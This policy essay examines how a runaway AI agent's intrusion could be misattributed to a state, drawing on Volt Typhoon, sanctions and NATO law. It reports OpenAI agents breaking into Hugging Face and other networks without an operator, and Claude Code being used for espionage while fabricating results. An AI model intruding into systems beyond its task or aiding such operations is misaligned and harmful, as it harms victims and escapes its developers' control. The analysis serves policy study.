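Volt Typhoon worries American officials more than ordinary spies do. TSA (2024), the American transport security agency, listed communications, energy, transport and water among the sectors the group had entered. In a fact sheet the next month, CISA (2024), the federal cybersecurity agency, and its partners assessed that the group was positioning itself for disruptive or destructive attacks in a major crisis or conflict with the United States, which would require it to keep its access until then.

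The group also relies heavily on tools already on the victim's network, so it leaves little malware for investigators to find. OpenAI's agents likewise made much of their progress using passwords and access keys that other people had left exposed. If an agent unintentionally entered an American water utility's network, the traces it left might look a lot like Volt Typhoon's.

Salt Typhoon is closer to traditional espionage. Its hackers obtained American officials' text messages and phone calls, according to SC Media. In Global Times' *China refutes US intelligence accusations of hacking* (2024), a Chinese spokesperson replied that China had "no interest" in using cyberspace to interfere in other countries' affairs.

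Chinese officials used to blame Volt Typhoon on criminals, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*. In three 2024 reports, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center argued instead that American agencies had invented the campaign, partly to get money from Congress. It also said these agencies had a tool for planting foreign-language text in malware to mislead investigators. WikiLeaks had published code for a CIA tool that could do this in 2017, but that doesn't show anyone used it in this case.

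The two governments could not settle the matter face to face either. *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal story that Chinese officials linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024. A former American official called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Media's Distorted and False Report* (2025), Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian called the story "complete disinformation" and urged the United States to behave responsibly "so as to avoid miscalculation".

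China makes much the same two charges against the United States. *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the virus response centre counted more than 270,000 overseas attacks on the information systems of the 2025 Asian Winter Games in Harbin. The security company 360 said it had found clues pointing to an NSA hacking unit. The count is weak evidence of who was responsible, and such totals often include failed attempts.

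The alleged intrusion into the National Time Service Center is more like Volt Typhoon. The centre keeps China's official time, and phone networks, banks and power grids need accurate clocks. Lin described the operation as preparation for possible large-scale destruction and complained that Washington had never responded.

American accusations usually include more details that outsiders can check, such as the names of companies and the dates of intrusions. But the general Chinese accusation is plausible, since documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had broken into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company.

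American officials also get details wrong. On 26 August 2026, the US Justice Department's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms* (2026) listed NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate and other federal bodies among the "victims" of QTFY. News outlets repeated the claim, including CNA in *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* (2026). Lin said the next day that the American statement lacked evidence. On 28 August, the department changed "victims" to "targets" because it had not claimed in its sworn affidavit that hackers breached all of them, according to *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later* (Stanciuc, 2026).

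The affidavit described confirmed intrusions, including some at Energy Department laboratories, so the correction did not vindicate China's denial. The department deserves credit for correcting itself within two days. Still, Chinese officials now have a real example of American exaggeration to cite the next time they are accused, even if the accusation is true.

### Anthropic accuses a Chinese state group

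Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributed an operation against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to breaking in, and Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The group succeeded in only a handful of cases. Claude sometimes hindered it by inventing results, such as passwords that did not work.

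Anthropic had "high confidence" in its attribution but did not explain how it had identified the hackers (The Star, *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack*, 2025). Lin said he was not familiar with the report and objected to accusations made without evidence.

Western specialists had doubts too. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, noted that Anthropic had left out indicators of compromise, traces such as the attacking computers' addresses that other organisations use to check whether the same hackers have attacked them. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint, and another researcher, Daniel Card, called the report "a marketing stunt". The Stack reported that the AI scientist Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments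 would regulate open-source models out of existence.

Most of this criticism concerned how much the AI had done, or Anthropic's motives, rather than whether China was responsible. Murray doubted that the hackers could have got Claude Code to work so reliably. That doubt looks weaker now, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face eight months later without any operator. The complaint about missing evidence is still fair. Anthropic may have had a strong case, since it could see the hackers' accounts and instructions, but outsiders can't judge that case from what the company published.

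Chinese officials dismissed an attribution by Anthropic, an American AI company. If an AI accident looked like an American attack, they would have little reason to trust another American AI company's logs as evidence that the United States had not attacked.

American investigators might have the opposite problem of getting no records. Lee (2026) writes in *Dark models* that Chinese AI companies do not report criminal incidents involving their products.

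### How suspicion would affect an ambiguous incident

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, an AI agent escapes from a Chinese company's test and gets into an American power company's systems. Analysts who have spent years on Volt Typhoon think there is an 80% chance that the Chinese state sent it and a 20% chance that it was an accident. Beijing denies sending it. The analysts assume that an innocent government would always deny it and that a guilty one would 99% of the time.

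By Bayes' rule, the probability of a state operation after Beijing's denial is 0.792 ÷ (0.792 + 0.200), still about 80%. If Beijing had a record of admitting half its operations, the denial would have reduced the probability to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.20), or about 67%. A government that denies everything therefore cannot clear itself by denying an operation it did not conduct. Washington, which rarely discusses its own operations, would have the same difficulty convincing Beijing.

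Chinese analysts would also already have a suspect. Feng quotes an unnamed expert who traces the hacking group NightEagle to the United States. The group reportedly steals from Chinese AI companies, among other targets, and turned to organisations using large language models as China's AI industry grew. An OpenAI agent looking for test answers might well target a Chinese AI company. The company 360 also told the Global Times that state-backed attacks were becoming more automated, so signs of an AI agent would not necessarily lead its analysts to suspect an accident.

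Suspicion extends to third countries. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. using "cybersecurity" to smear China* (2026) reports that on 14 July 2026, before the public knew of the Hugging Face intrusion, China rejected reports that the United States and Paraguay had found Chinese-linked hackers in Paraguayan government systems. If OpenAI's agents had entered a Paraguayan ministry that week, investigators would probably have suspected China first.

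AI agents carried out a deliberate attack in the same month. According to Lee, up to eight agents spent four days in Taiwanese government systems in early July. They compromised at least 85 accounts, took more than 2,500 personnel records and then turned towards the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Dream, the Israeli security firm that described the attack, could not determine which AI model the agents used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but did not name a culprit. Investigators who had just worked on this case would have had good reason to suspect that an attacker was behind the Hugging Face agents too.

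### How people in both countries read the July incident

Commentators in China and the United States treated the Hugging Face intrusion as an accident. On 3 August, the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review* published *Who's watching the machines?* (2026), which described an attack "with no human direction" and blamed an industry that puts speed before safety. The article did not suggest that the American government had ordered the intrusion, although it later mentioned a reported American use of AI in a military strike in Venezuela.

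The magazine also claimed that Chinese AI security technology had "ultimately neutralized" the incident. This was an exaggeration, since Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to analyse the attack, but the company itself stopped the intrusion.

The American analyst Justin Sherman drew a different lesson from the same fact. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026), he argued that a ban on Chinese models would have deprived one American company of a useful defence against another. He still thought that Chinese models could contain hidden flaws and that Beijing's use of AI agents for hacking was a serious risk.

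In an interview with Hendrix (2026) in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations said he had expected an incident like this but would have guessed that criminals would cause it.

These calm reactions are only mildly encouraging, because all of these people commented after OpenAI had admitted responsibility. A Chinese magazine had no reason to doubt an admission that embarrassed an American company.

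### Why the accusations have not led to force

Neither government is known to have used military force over any of the accusations in the table. The United States has responded with indictments, sanctions and seizures of hacking tools, and China with denials and accusations of its own. These statements have become routine, which probably lowers the risk that a single wrong accusation leads to a more serious conflict.

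Taiwan's experience is further evidence of restraint. Its National Security Bureau counted about 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2025. When Lee visited in July 2026, people mentioned the previous year's similar figure without much alarm. Graham Webster, a China specialist at Stanford, told Hendrix that the United States and China had for several years been able to seriously harm each other through hacking. He said that using that ability to the full would mean war, and that both had kept most of their activity below that level.

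Accusations have not ended diplomacy. On 8 October 2026 the US Justice Department's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Vulnerability Scanning and Spear Phishing Tools* (2026) announced its second action in two years against Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company with government contracts. Beijing replied the next day in People's Daily's *China urges U.S. to build relationship characterized by peace, stability, mutual respect* (2026), complaining of double standards but also proposing talks on an equal footing.

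In July, Nguyen, who had worked on cyber talks between the United States and China for more than a decade, doubted that the two countries would agree on anything until a major incident forced them to. They agreed on the AI incident channel two months later. Either he was too pessimistic, or the July incident was major enough to force an agreement.

Mutual accusations can still make cooperation harder. A Chinese spokesperson said Britain's forecast about Chinese hacking had damaged Britain's credibility as a partner on AI security, according to Xinhua's *China expresses grave concern over speculative accusation brought by UK* (2026).

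The record of restraint also comes almost entirely from cases of theft and covert access. Nobody in these cases is known to have switched off a power grid or a water supply, so they don't show how either government would react to that. An AI accident could be the first such case. If American infrastructure began to fail during a crisis over Taiwan, officials would remember their own agencies' 2024 warning that Volt Typhoon was preparing to cause such failures.

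## What penalties follow when a state is blamed?

A government that blames another state for an intrusion can stop at a public accusation, or it can charge individual hackers, impose sanctions, expel diplomats or order a secret cyber operation. If an AI agent caused the intrusion by accident, a slower penalty gives its developer a better chance of finding the agent's activity in its logs before the wrong country is punished.

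| Penalty | Who decides | Standard of proof | Usual speed | How hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public naming | Ministers or the president | None in law | Weeks to years | Easy on paper, embarrassing in practice |
| US indictment | Prosecutors and a grand jury | Probable cause, and proof beyond reasonable doubt at trial | Months to years | Prosecutors can drop the charges |
| US sanctions | The president and the Treasury | The government's own finding | Weeks to months | Easy, unless Congress objects |
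| EU sanctions | All the member governments together | Enough evidence to survive a challenge in the EU's courts | Often years | They lapse unless governments renew them |
| Expulsion | The host government | None in law | Days | Hard, because the diplomats have left |
| Covert cyber response | The president, or officials he authorises | Secret | Hours to months | Sometimes impossible |

### Sony, the 2016 election and SolarWinds

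On 24 November 2014, hackers crippled the computers of Sony Pictures, a film studio that was about to release a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. The FBI blamed North Korea on 19 December. On 2 January 2015, 39 days after the attack, President Obama ordered sanctions. Officials called them the first US sanctions for a direct cyberattack on an American company (Dwyer, 2015, *President Obama Sanctions North Korea After Sony Cyberattack*).

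When Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew announced sanctions on North Korea over the Sony hack, he said the investigation was still going on, according to WAMC's *Obama authorizes new sanctions on North Korea over Sony hack* (2015). In *Executive Order 13687*, Obama (2015) relied on his own finding and on a law that gives presidents emergency economic powers. The order covered any North Korean official, so the Treasury did not have to connect the people it sanctioned with the hack. Some private researchers suspected Sony insiders instead. American prosecutors published much fuller evidence in September 2018, when they charged a North Korean programmer. The attribution has held up well, but nothing in the procedure would have delayed the sanctions if it had been wrong.

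American agencies publicly accused Russia of interfering in the presidential election on 7 October 2016, but Obama did not impose penalties until 29 December. He expelled 35 Russian officials, closed two Russian compounds and sanctioned nine people and organisations, including the intelligence services GRU and FSB. The expelled officials and their families had 72 hours to leave, according to WJR, a Detroit radio station. Obama had to amend the existing sanctions order because it did not cover election interference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Obama slaps Russia with expulsions and broad sanctions* (2016). The government imposed the penalties before releasing the public report it had promised on the evidence, according to PBS's *U.S. slaps sanctions on Russia, expels 35 diplomats*.

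The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations lets a host government expel any diplomat at any time without giving a reason, so nobody had to prove that any of the 35 expelled diplomats had hacked anything.

Sanctions can be harder to lift than to impose. Three weeks before Donald Trump took office, RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, wondered whether he would keep the Russian sanctions, since he had dismissed the intelligence behind them. A law enacted in August 2017 gave Congress the right to review any significant easing. If the accusation had been mistaken, a president who wanted to ease the sanctions would have needed to persuade Congress too.

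The SolarWinds case went more slowly. Hackers had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, an American company that makes network management software, and the operation came to light on 13 December 2020. On 5 January 2021 the outgoing administration said the intrusion was "likely of Russian origin". According to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021), the intelligence agencies took another hundred days to reach high confidence that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, was responsible. President Biden then expelled ten members of the Russian mission and signed a new sanctions order.

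According to The Nation Thailand's *U.S. imposes economic sanctions on Russia over cyberspying*, officials said on the same day that they were not sanctioning Russia over a report that its officers had offered bounties for killing American soldiers in Afghanistan. The agencies had only low to moderate confidence in the report, which officials did not consider enough. That administration, at least, seems to have had an informal standard for sanctions somewhere above moderate confidence. Such a standard helps prevent mistaken punishment, but it is weak protection if the analysts never considered an accident.

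If Services Australia had noticed OpenAI's agent on 19 June 2026 and Australia had blamed a foreign state, sanctions at the pace of the Sony case would have come on 28 July, two weeks before the date by which OpenAI's security team had logged the incident. At the pace of the SolarWinds case, they would have come on 20 October, almost six weeks after OpenAI's email. Nobody would impose sanctions over medical spending statistics, but the developer might be just as slow to notice that its agent had shut down a hospital.

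### Indictments and European listings

American prosecutors must persuade a grand jury that there is probable cause before they can indict someone. A conviction requires much stronger proof, but foreign intelligence officers rarely stand trial. In practice, the more important requirement is that prosecutors usually have to identify a person and describe what that person did. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, points out that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. If an escaped AI agent were responsible, prosecutors would look for its operator and find nobody, which might be the first strong sign that something was wrong with the accusation.

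That safeguard works only if the government waits for the prosecutors. On 24 August 2026, the US Treasury sanctioned a group of hackers from Iran's intelligence ministry, the week after prosecutors charged four of them (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack*). The hacking dated back to 2023. Greig reports that the sanctions were part of a wider package meant to pressure Iran while the United States tried to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. The timing of a penalty may therefore depend as much on the wider relationship between the two states as on the evidence.

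The European Union is much slower. Its sanctions regime of May 2019 lets it freeze the assets of hackers and their supporters and ban them from travelling to the EU, but every member government has to agree. The first listings came on 30 July 2020 and covered six people and three organisations, according to *EU imposes the first ever sanctions against cyber-attacks* (2020), from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Two of the attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, were by then three years old. The Council of the EU's timeline, *Sanctions against cyber-attacks*, shows that other cases took longer. The EU punished a 2015 attack on the German parliament in October 2020, and 2020 attacks on Estonia in January 2025. At that pace, an AI developer would have years to disclose an accident before the EU imposed sanctions over it.

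The Council of the EU's *Council Decision concerning restrictive measures against cyber-attacks threatening the Union* (2019) also contains safeguards that would help in an accident. It directs sanctions at attacks that are "wilfully carried out", and it separates putting a hacker on the sanctions list from blaming a state, which is left to each member government. The Council must give its reasons for a listing and review it if someone presents substantial new evidence. However, the intent requirement appears only in the preamble. The binding articles define an attack as unauthorised access or interference with a significant effect, and they extend to anyone who facilitates one "by action or omission". The EU could conceivably list a careless AI company without accusing anyone of ordering an attack.

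More recently the EU has used the regime against companies and, alongside the sanctions, accused a state directly. On 16 March 2026 it sanctioned two Chinese companies and an Iranian one, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted restrictive measures against entities* (2026). One was Integrity Technology Group, whose products had allegedly helped hackers compromise more than 65,000 devices. On 13 July the EU added nine people and four organisations, its largest set of cyber sanctions so far, and publicly held a unit of Russia's FSB responsible for spying and sabotage. Britain acted in parallel for the first time, according to the EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026). NATO's council then called on Russia to stop. With so many governments committed to the accusation, correcting it would have been awkward for all of them.

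### Secret replies

In *Statement on United States Actions in Response to Malicious Cyber Activity*, Obama (2016) said that the government would not publicise some of its response to Russia. Little is known about how officials weigh the evidence for such operations. In 2018 President Trump made it easier for the military to approve them without asking him each time, so the decision may not reach the White House.

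North Korea's internet connection failed for several hours on 22 December 2014, three days after President Obama had promised to respond to the Sony hack. North Korea blamed the United States. *U.S. sanctions North Korea over Sony hack* (Miller, 2015) reports that the White House called the January 2015 sanctions the "first aspect of our response", which implied that the United States had not caused the outage. A senior congressman said in 2015 that the outage was American retaliation, while some security researchers thought amateurs could have caused it, and the public still doesn't know who was right.

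A covert response is probably the worst penalty to impose by mistake, because it doesn't tell the innocent state what it is accused of, as expelling its diplomats would. If the state finds foreign intruders in its networks, it has to work out who they are and what they want, and it may well conclude that someone has started a campaign against it.

### What the law says about acting on a mistake

Most of these penalties need no legal justification. A government can lawfully expel diplomats who have done nothing wrong, for example. International lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts *retorsion*. The International Law Commission (2001), the UN body that drafted the rules on state responsibility, lists embargoes, the withdrawal of aid and limits on diplomatic relations as examples.

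A *countermeasure* is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that a wronged state takes against the state responsible. Disabling a foreign government's servers or freezing its assets might qualify. The Commission sets fairly strict conditions. The target state must have committed a wrongful act, and the victim normally has to demand that it stop and make amends, and offer to negotiate. The response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. Its purpose must be to get the other state to comply, not to punish it.

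A state is not excused because its mistake was honest. The Commission writes that a state relying on its own assessment does so "at its own risk", and it may be responsible for a wrongful act if the assessment was wrong. If a government disabled a foreign ministry's servers in response to an AI accident, it might be the only state to have broken the law. The law would then allow the innocent state to continue the dispute with countermeasures of its own.

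Even a correct attribution doesn't always justify a countermeasure. International law has no clear ban on peacetime spying, and governments disagree about whether simply entering another state's computers violates its sovereignty. Britain has long doubted that a separate rule against such entry exists.

### Is a government responsible for its AI companies?

A company's conduct legally counts as a state's only if the company was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) explains how demanding this test is. In a 1986 case about the American-backed Contra rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that a state was not responsible for a group's actions merely because it had financed, organised and equipped the group and even selected its targets. No evidence suggests that the American government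 told OpenAI's agents to do anything, so the intrusion at Hugging Face was not legally an act of the United States.

If the model had come from a Chinese company, Schneier wrote, "This would be an international crisis." The legal test would have been the same. American officials would no doubt have pointed to a 2017 Chinese law that requires organisations to assist the intelligence services. But the test applies to the particular operation, and a general duty to assist is not an instruction to break into a particular network.

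The answer changes if a government agency runs the agent. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* argues that the conduct of a state's own organ is the state's conduct, whatever carried out the action. An army whose defensive AI system broke into a neighbour's network could not escape responsibility by proving that nobody had ordered the break-in. It is less clear whether the break-in would be wrongful without any intent. Tsvetelina van Benthem examines that question in *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), using much the same example.

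A government can also be responsible for its own failure to prevent harm. In the Trail Smelter case, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter that damaged land in the United States. Canada had agreed to the arbitration and to pay for earlier damage, so the case is an imperfect precedent. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that damaged two British warships in its waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The court never established who had laid them.

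Governments disagree about how far this duty extends to computers. UN experts agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, but presented this as a voluntary norm. France and Germany treat the duty as binding, while the United States has said it does not see enough state practice to support that view. Human rights law puts duties on states and not directly on companies, as *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains, so it cannot be used to bypass the government and hold a company directly responsible.

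Much would depend on what the government knew. In July 2026 OpenAI itself did not know until the twelfth day, so it would be hard to argue that Washington knew sooner. Ignorance becomes a weaker defence with each case. By 2 October, EJIL: Talk! could list the Australian breach, a German website that OpenAI's agents had taken over in the spring, and a fourth intrusion by an early version of Anthropic's Claude. A victim of the next accident could reasonably say that American officials had plenty of warning and did too little.

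If the victim successfully argued that the other state had failed to supervise its AI, it could take countermeasures, but only ones proportionate to that failure. Treating the failure as a deliberate attack would still be a serious mistake.

### Do penalties deter, and do they provoke replies?

Penalties do not appear to have stopped Russian cyberattacks. Obama sanctioned the GRU in December 2016. According to American prosecutors, its officers released NotPetya six months later and attacked the Winter Olympics in February 2018. Obama also sanctioned Igor Kostyukov, then the GRU's first deputy chief, who has since become its head. When the EU announced its package in July 2026, its foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, described the FSB's cyber activity as having "growing severity", according to the Associated Press's *EU and Britain target Russian intelligence officers over a major cyberspying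 campaign* (2026). The EU dated the campaign back to 2010, so it had continued through a decade and a half of Western penalties.

China offers the best evidence that penalties can deter hacking. The United States charged five Chinese officers with commercial spying in 2014 and threatened sanctions the next year, and in September 2015 President Xi Jinping promised that China would not steal trade secrets by hacking. The security firm FireEye then reported a sharp fall in intrusions by Chinese groups. But the fall had begun before the promise, and China was reorganising its armed forces at the time, so the threat of sanctions may explain only part of it. Deterrence is also hard to measure because nobody can count the attacks that governments decided against.

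An accident has no attacker to deter, but penalties might still push a government to supervise its AI companies more closely. They might also make a company slower to admit it caused the accident, if admitting it would expose its own government to penalties.

Russia has usually replied in kind, though not always at once. The day after the SolarWinds measures, it announced that it would expel ten American diplomats, the same number of its own that the United States was expelling. In December 2016 it had threatened to retaliate, but President Putin held back, apparently hoping for better relations under Trump. In July 2017, as Congress was passing its sanctions law, he ordered the United States to cut its staff in Russia by 755 people. The United States closed a Russian consulate a month later. Albania went further than either country in 2022, when it broke off relations with Iran over a cyberattack.

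These exchanges stayed diplomatic. An innocent state would probably reply in much the same way, since it has at least as much reason to be angry as a guilty one. Repeated expulsions cause a particular problem after an accident, because they leave both embassies with fewer people who could pass on the real explanation once it is known.

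## Could an AI accident trigger a collective-defence commitment?

A government that blames another state for serious damage can respond with sanctions and expulsions, but it and its allies may use force in self-defence only if it has suffered what lawyers call an *armed attack*. The same threshold applies to NATO's Article 5, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The AI accidents known so far fall well below this threshold, but an accident that killed people might meet it.

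### What counts as an armed attack

The UN Charter bans the use of force between states. Article 51 makes an exception for self-defence, by one state or several together, "if an armed attack occurs", but the Charter does not define "armed attack". In the 1986 Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice limited the term to "the most grave forms of the use of force", as opposed to something like a "mere frontier incident". The court distinguished the two by their "scale and effects" but gave no figures.

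The Tallinn Manual adopts the same test for hacking. Its experts agreed that a cyber operation causing significant injury or physical damage would qualify, and that spying, data theft and short interruptions of non-essential services would not. They disagreed about severe harm without physical damage, such as a hack that crashes the New York Stock Exchange. Schmitt (2017), who directed the project, concedes in *Peacetime Cyber Responses and Wartime Cyber Operations Under International Law* that the test is "of little practical use". He expects governments to settle the question through what they do and say after real attacks.

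CCDCOE's *Self-defence* collects governments' published positions on which cyberattacks would justify self-defence. Denmark's examples are a hack that makes planes crash by disabling air traffic control and one that seriously damages a power station. France would include attacks that cause considerable economic damage, or a failure of infrastructure that could paralyse large parts of the country. Finland has left open whether the collapse of a financial system would count. The United States has the lowest threshold, since it holds that any unlawful use of force gives the victim a right to self-defence.

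Germany says that deciding whether an incident counts as an armed attack is a political decision within the framework of international law, and that it depends on the strategic context as well as the technical facts. A blackout might therefore count as an armed attack during a crisis even if it would not at a calmer time.

### Does it matter that nobody meant it?

The Tallinn Manual considers a spying operation that unexpectedly wrecks the computers it was meant to watch. Most of its experts thought that whether this was an armed attack depended only on its scale and effects, not on intention, but some disagreed. In this example a state meant to break into the computers, whereas an AI accident might happen without anyone intending a break-in.

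The International Court of Justice has given some support to the minority. In 1987 and 1988 American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms after a missile struck a tanker under the American flag and a mine damaged an American warship. The court rejected the American claim of self-defence in its 2003 Oil Platforms judgment. Among other things, it noted a lack of proof that a mine which hit another ship was laid "with the specific intention of harming that ship". Lawyers still argue over whether the court meant to make intention a general requirement.

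States also disagree about who can commit an armed attack. France and Brazil say that a state must be behind it, which would normally rule out a private company's runaway agent. Germany, Denmark and the United States accept that non-state groups can commit one, though they mainly have terrorists in mind. Most of the experts on the manual's first edition would have included technology companies. If they are right, and if intention is irrelevant, a company could commit an armed attack by accident.

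Even so, the victim could use force only if no milder measure would stop the attack. If the developer can shut the agent down, or the victim can block it, bombing a data centre is unnecessary and therefore unlawful. The right to self-defence also ends with the attack, so a missile strike three weeks later would be retaliation. Schmitt allows an exception if the victim reasonably expects more attacks of the same gravity, because it may then treat them all as one campaign.

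| Accident | Is the harm grave enough? | Other obstacles to using force |
|---|---|---|
| An agent steals government data | No | The theft is usually over |
| An agent blacks out a region for several hours | Disputed, unless people die or equipment breaks | Power is back before anyone knows the cause |
| An agent disables a hospital's systems and several patients die | Possibly | Doctors must link the deaths to the failure, and someone may already have stopped the agent |

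The known OpenAI incidents belong in the first row. It would make no difference if the files had been military secrets.

A blackout is harder to judge. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for a few hours, and they caused another blackout there a year later. Yet France wrote in 2019 that no state had ever classed a cyberattack against itself as an armed attack. That suggests states set a fairly high threshold in practice, although a long winter blackout with many deaths would be a different case.

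Hospital deaths come closest to the threshold, but their cause may take a long time to establish. In June 2024 criminals crippled a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals. A year later one of the hospital trusts confirmed that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. Britain treated the incident as a crime. If several patients died in one night while a foreign AI agent was still active in the hospital's network, ministers would be under much more pressure to call it an attack.

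The Tallinn experts agreed that a series of related operations could together amount to an armed attack if they had the same originator, or originators acting in concert. France takes a similar view. If analysts wrongly attribute an AI accident to a state hacking group they already follow, they will add its damage to everything else that group has done, and the total may cross the threshold for an armed attack even if no single incident would.

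### Self-defence by mistake

On 3 July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's crew had mistaken the plane for an attacking fighter. The United States suggested that such an honest mistake need not be unlawful, and several other governments seemed to agree. The United States later paid compensation to the families without admitting liability.

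Lawyers have written little about whether such a mistake excuses a state that responds with force. On a strict reading of Article 51, a state may defend itself only if an armed attack occurs, so using force by mistake is a violation even if the state was careful. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 is more lenient and judges the state by whether its decision was reasonable given the information it had at the time. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic tentatively accepts an excuse for honest and reasonable mistakes, but only when someone has to react on the spot.

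Oddly, good faith does not excuse a state that takes a mistaken countermeasure, but it might excuse one that fires missiles in mistaken self-defence. The difference makes some sense when a ship's captain has a few minutes to decide, but much less when ministers have had three weeks. The excuse would therefore be weak in most AI accidents, and weaker still if nobody had asked whether the intrusion was an accident, since several accidental intrusions are now on record.

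The accuser also needs proof. In the Oil Platforms case, American forces had found mines near the damaged warship with serial numbers matching other Iranian mines. The court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and held that the United States had to prove that Iran was responsible. The best public evidence in a hacking case is often of the same kind, such as similar tools and matching code. However, the prospect of losing in court is unlikely to deter a frightened government, since the Oil Platforms judgment came 15 years after the second American attack.

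Even if the mistake was reasonable, the accused state could claim self-defence in its turn.

A government that doesn't know who is responsible has a safer legal option, the *plea of necessity*, which lets it take otherwise unlawful steps when an essential interest faces grave and imminent danger. A health ministry might, for example, disable a foreign server that was shutting down its hospitals. Schmitt points out that a state can rely on necessity even when it doesn't know who is behind the operation. The step must be the only way to protect the interest, and it must not put another state in comparable danger. It is very uncertain whether necessity could ever justify force. For an accident still in progress, necessity fits better than self-defence because the victim can stop the damage without accusing anyone.

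### How NATO decides

Poland considered requesting formal talks under Article 4 of NATO's treaty over the missile at Przewodów. NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4* lists nine such requests up to September 2025, five of them from Turkey and none over a cyber incident. Members can also talk without a formal request, as they did on 12 August 2026 over violations of Polish and Romanian airspace, according to Grosswald's *NATO Calls the Poland and Romania Airspace Violations Evidence of Russia's Increasing* (2026).

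Unlike consultation, Article 5 creates a commitment, though a looser one than its reputation suggests. NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5* gives two conditions: a member has suffered an armed attack, and it requests assistance or consents to it. The treaty sets out no procedure for deciding whether these conditions are met. If they are, each ally takes "such action as it deems necessary", which need not include force. In the late 1940s, the Europeans wanted the United States to promise to send troops automatically, but it refused.

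NATO makes collective decisions by consensus. Michel's *NATO Decisionmaking* explains that nobody can force a member to approve an action against its will. A single government that doubts the evidence can therefore stop the alliance from acting collectively.

At their Wales summit in September 2014, NATO's leaders declared cyber defence part of collective defence. They said the North Atlantic Council, on which all members sit, would decide case by case whether a cyberattack led to Article 5. Sorin Ducaru, a senior NATO official, told Breaking Defense that Article 5 "was never designed to be triggered by a certain threshold" (*NATO's Hews to Strategic Ambiguity on Cyber Deterrence*, 2014). In 2016 the allies recognised cyberspace as a domain of military operations, like land, sea and air. In 2021 they added that "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might in some circumstances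 amount to an armed attack (The Register, 2021). Under that wording too, a wrongly attributed accident could be counted with other incidents and help them qualify as an armed attack.

NATO's threshold for collective defence is vague partly by design. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee in 2025 that the vagueness keeps adversaries from knowing exactly where the threshold is, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. That is a good argument when adversaries plan their attacks, but an AI agent doesn't take NATO's reaction into account. If a company loses control of one, its government would be better off knowing how much damage would trigger a collective response.

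### September 2001

NATO has invoked Article 5 only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Buckley (2006), then an assistant secretary general, recalls that he and his colleagues drafted the statement that evening without instructions from any government. They first agreed that the attack was "armed" because the hijackers had used the planes as missiles. To distinguish it from ordinary terrorism, they considered its scale and whether someone had directed it from abroad.

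NATO's members did not yet know who had carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, so they declared in a statement published the next evening that Article 5 would cover the attack "if it is determined that this attack was directed from abroad" (NATO, 2001).

The draft went from Buckley's office to publication in less than 16 hours, almost unchanged. A few governments first wanted assurance that each ally would choose its own response and that any joint military action would need a further decision. NATO's legal adviser gave them that assurance in a short memorandum. Buckley remembers near-unanimous support from the start, but George Robertson, the secretary general, remembered that it took more work, including a five-and-a-half-hour meeting and many calls to capitals, according to NATO (2016).

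On 2 October an American official gave the allies a classified briefing on the investigation. Robertson announced, in a statement published by NATO (2001), that the evidence pointed "conclusively" to al-Qaeda and that the condition had been met. Two days later the allies agreed on eight measures, including more intelligence-sharing and access to ports and airfields. Thirteen countries supplied crews for the radar planes that helped patrol American skies. The bombing of Afghanistan, which began on 7 October, was an American and British operation, not a NATO one.

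The condition was sensible because it let the allies show solidarity at once while keeping the question of blame open for another 20 days. Governments could do the same after a suspected cyberattack by promising support if investigators establish that a state ordered it.

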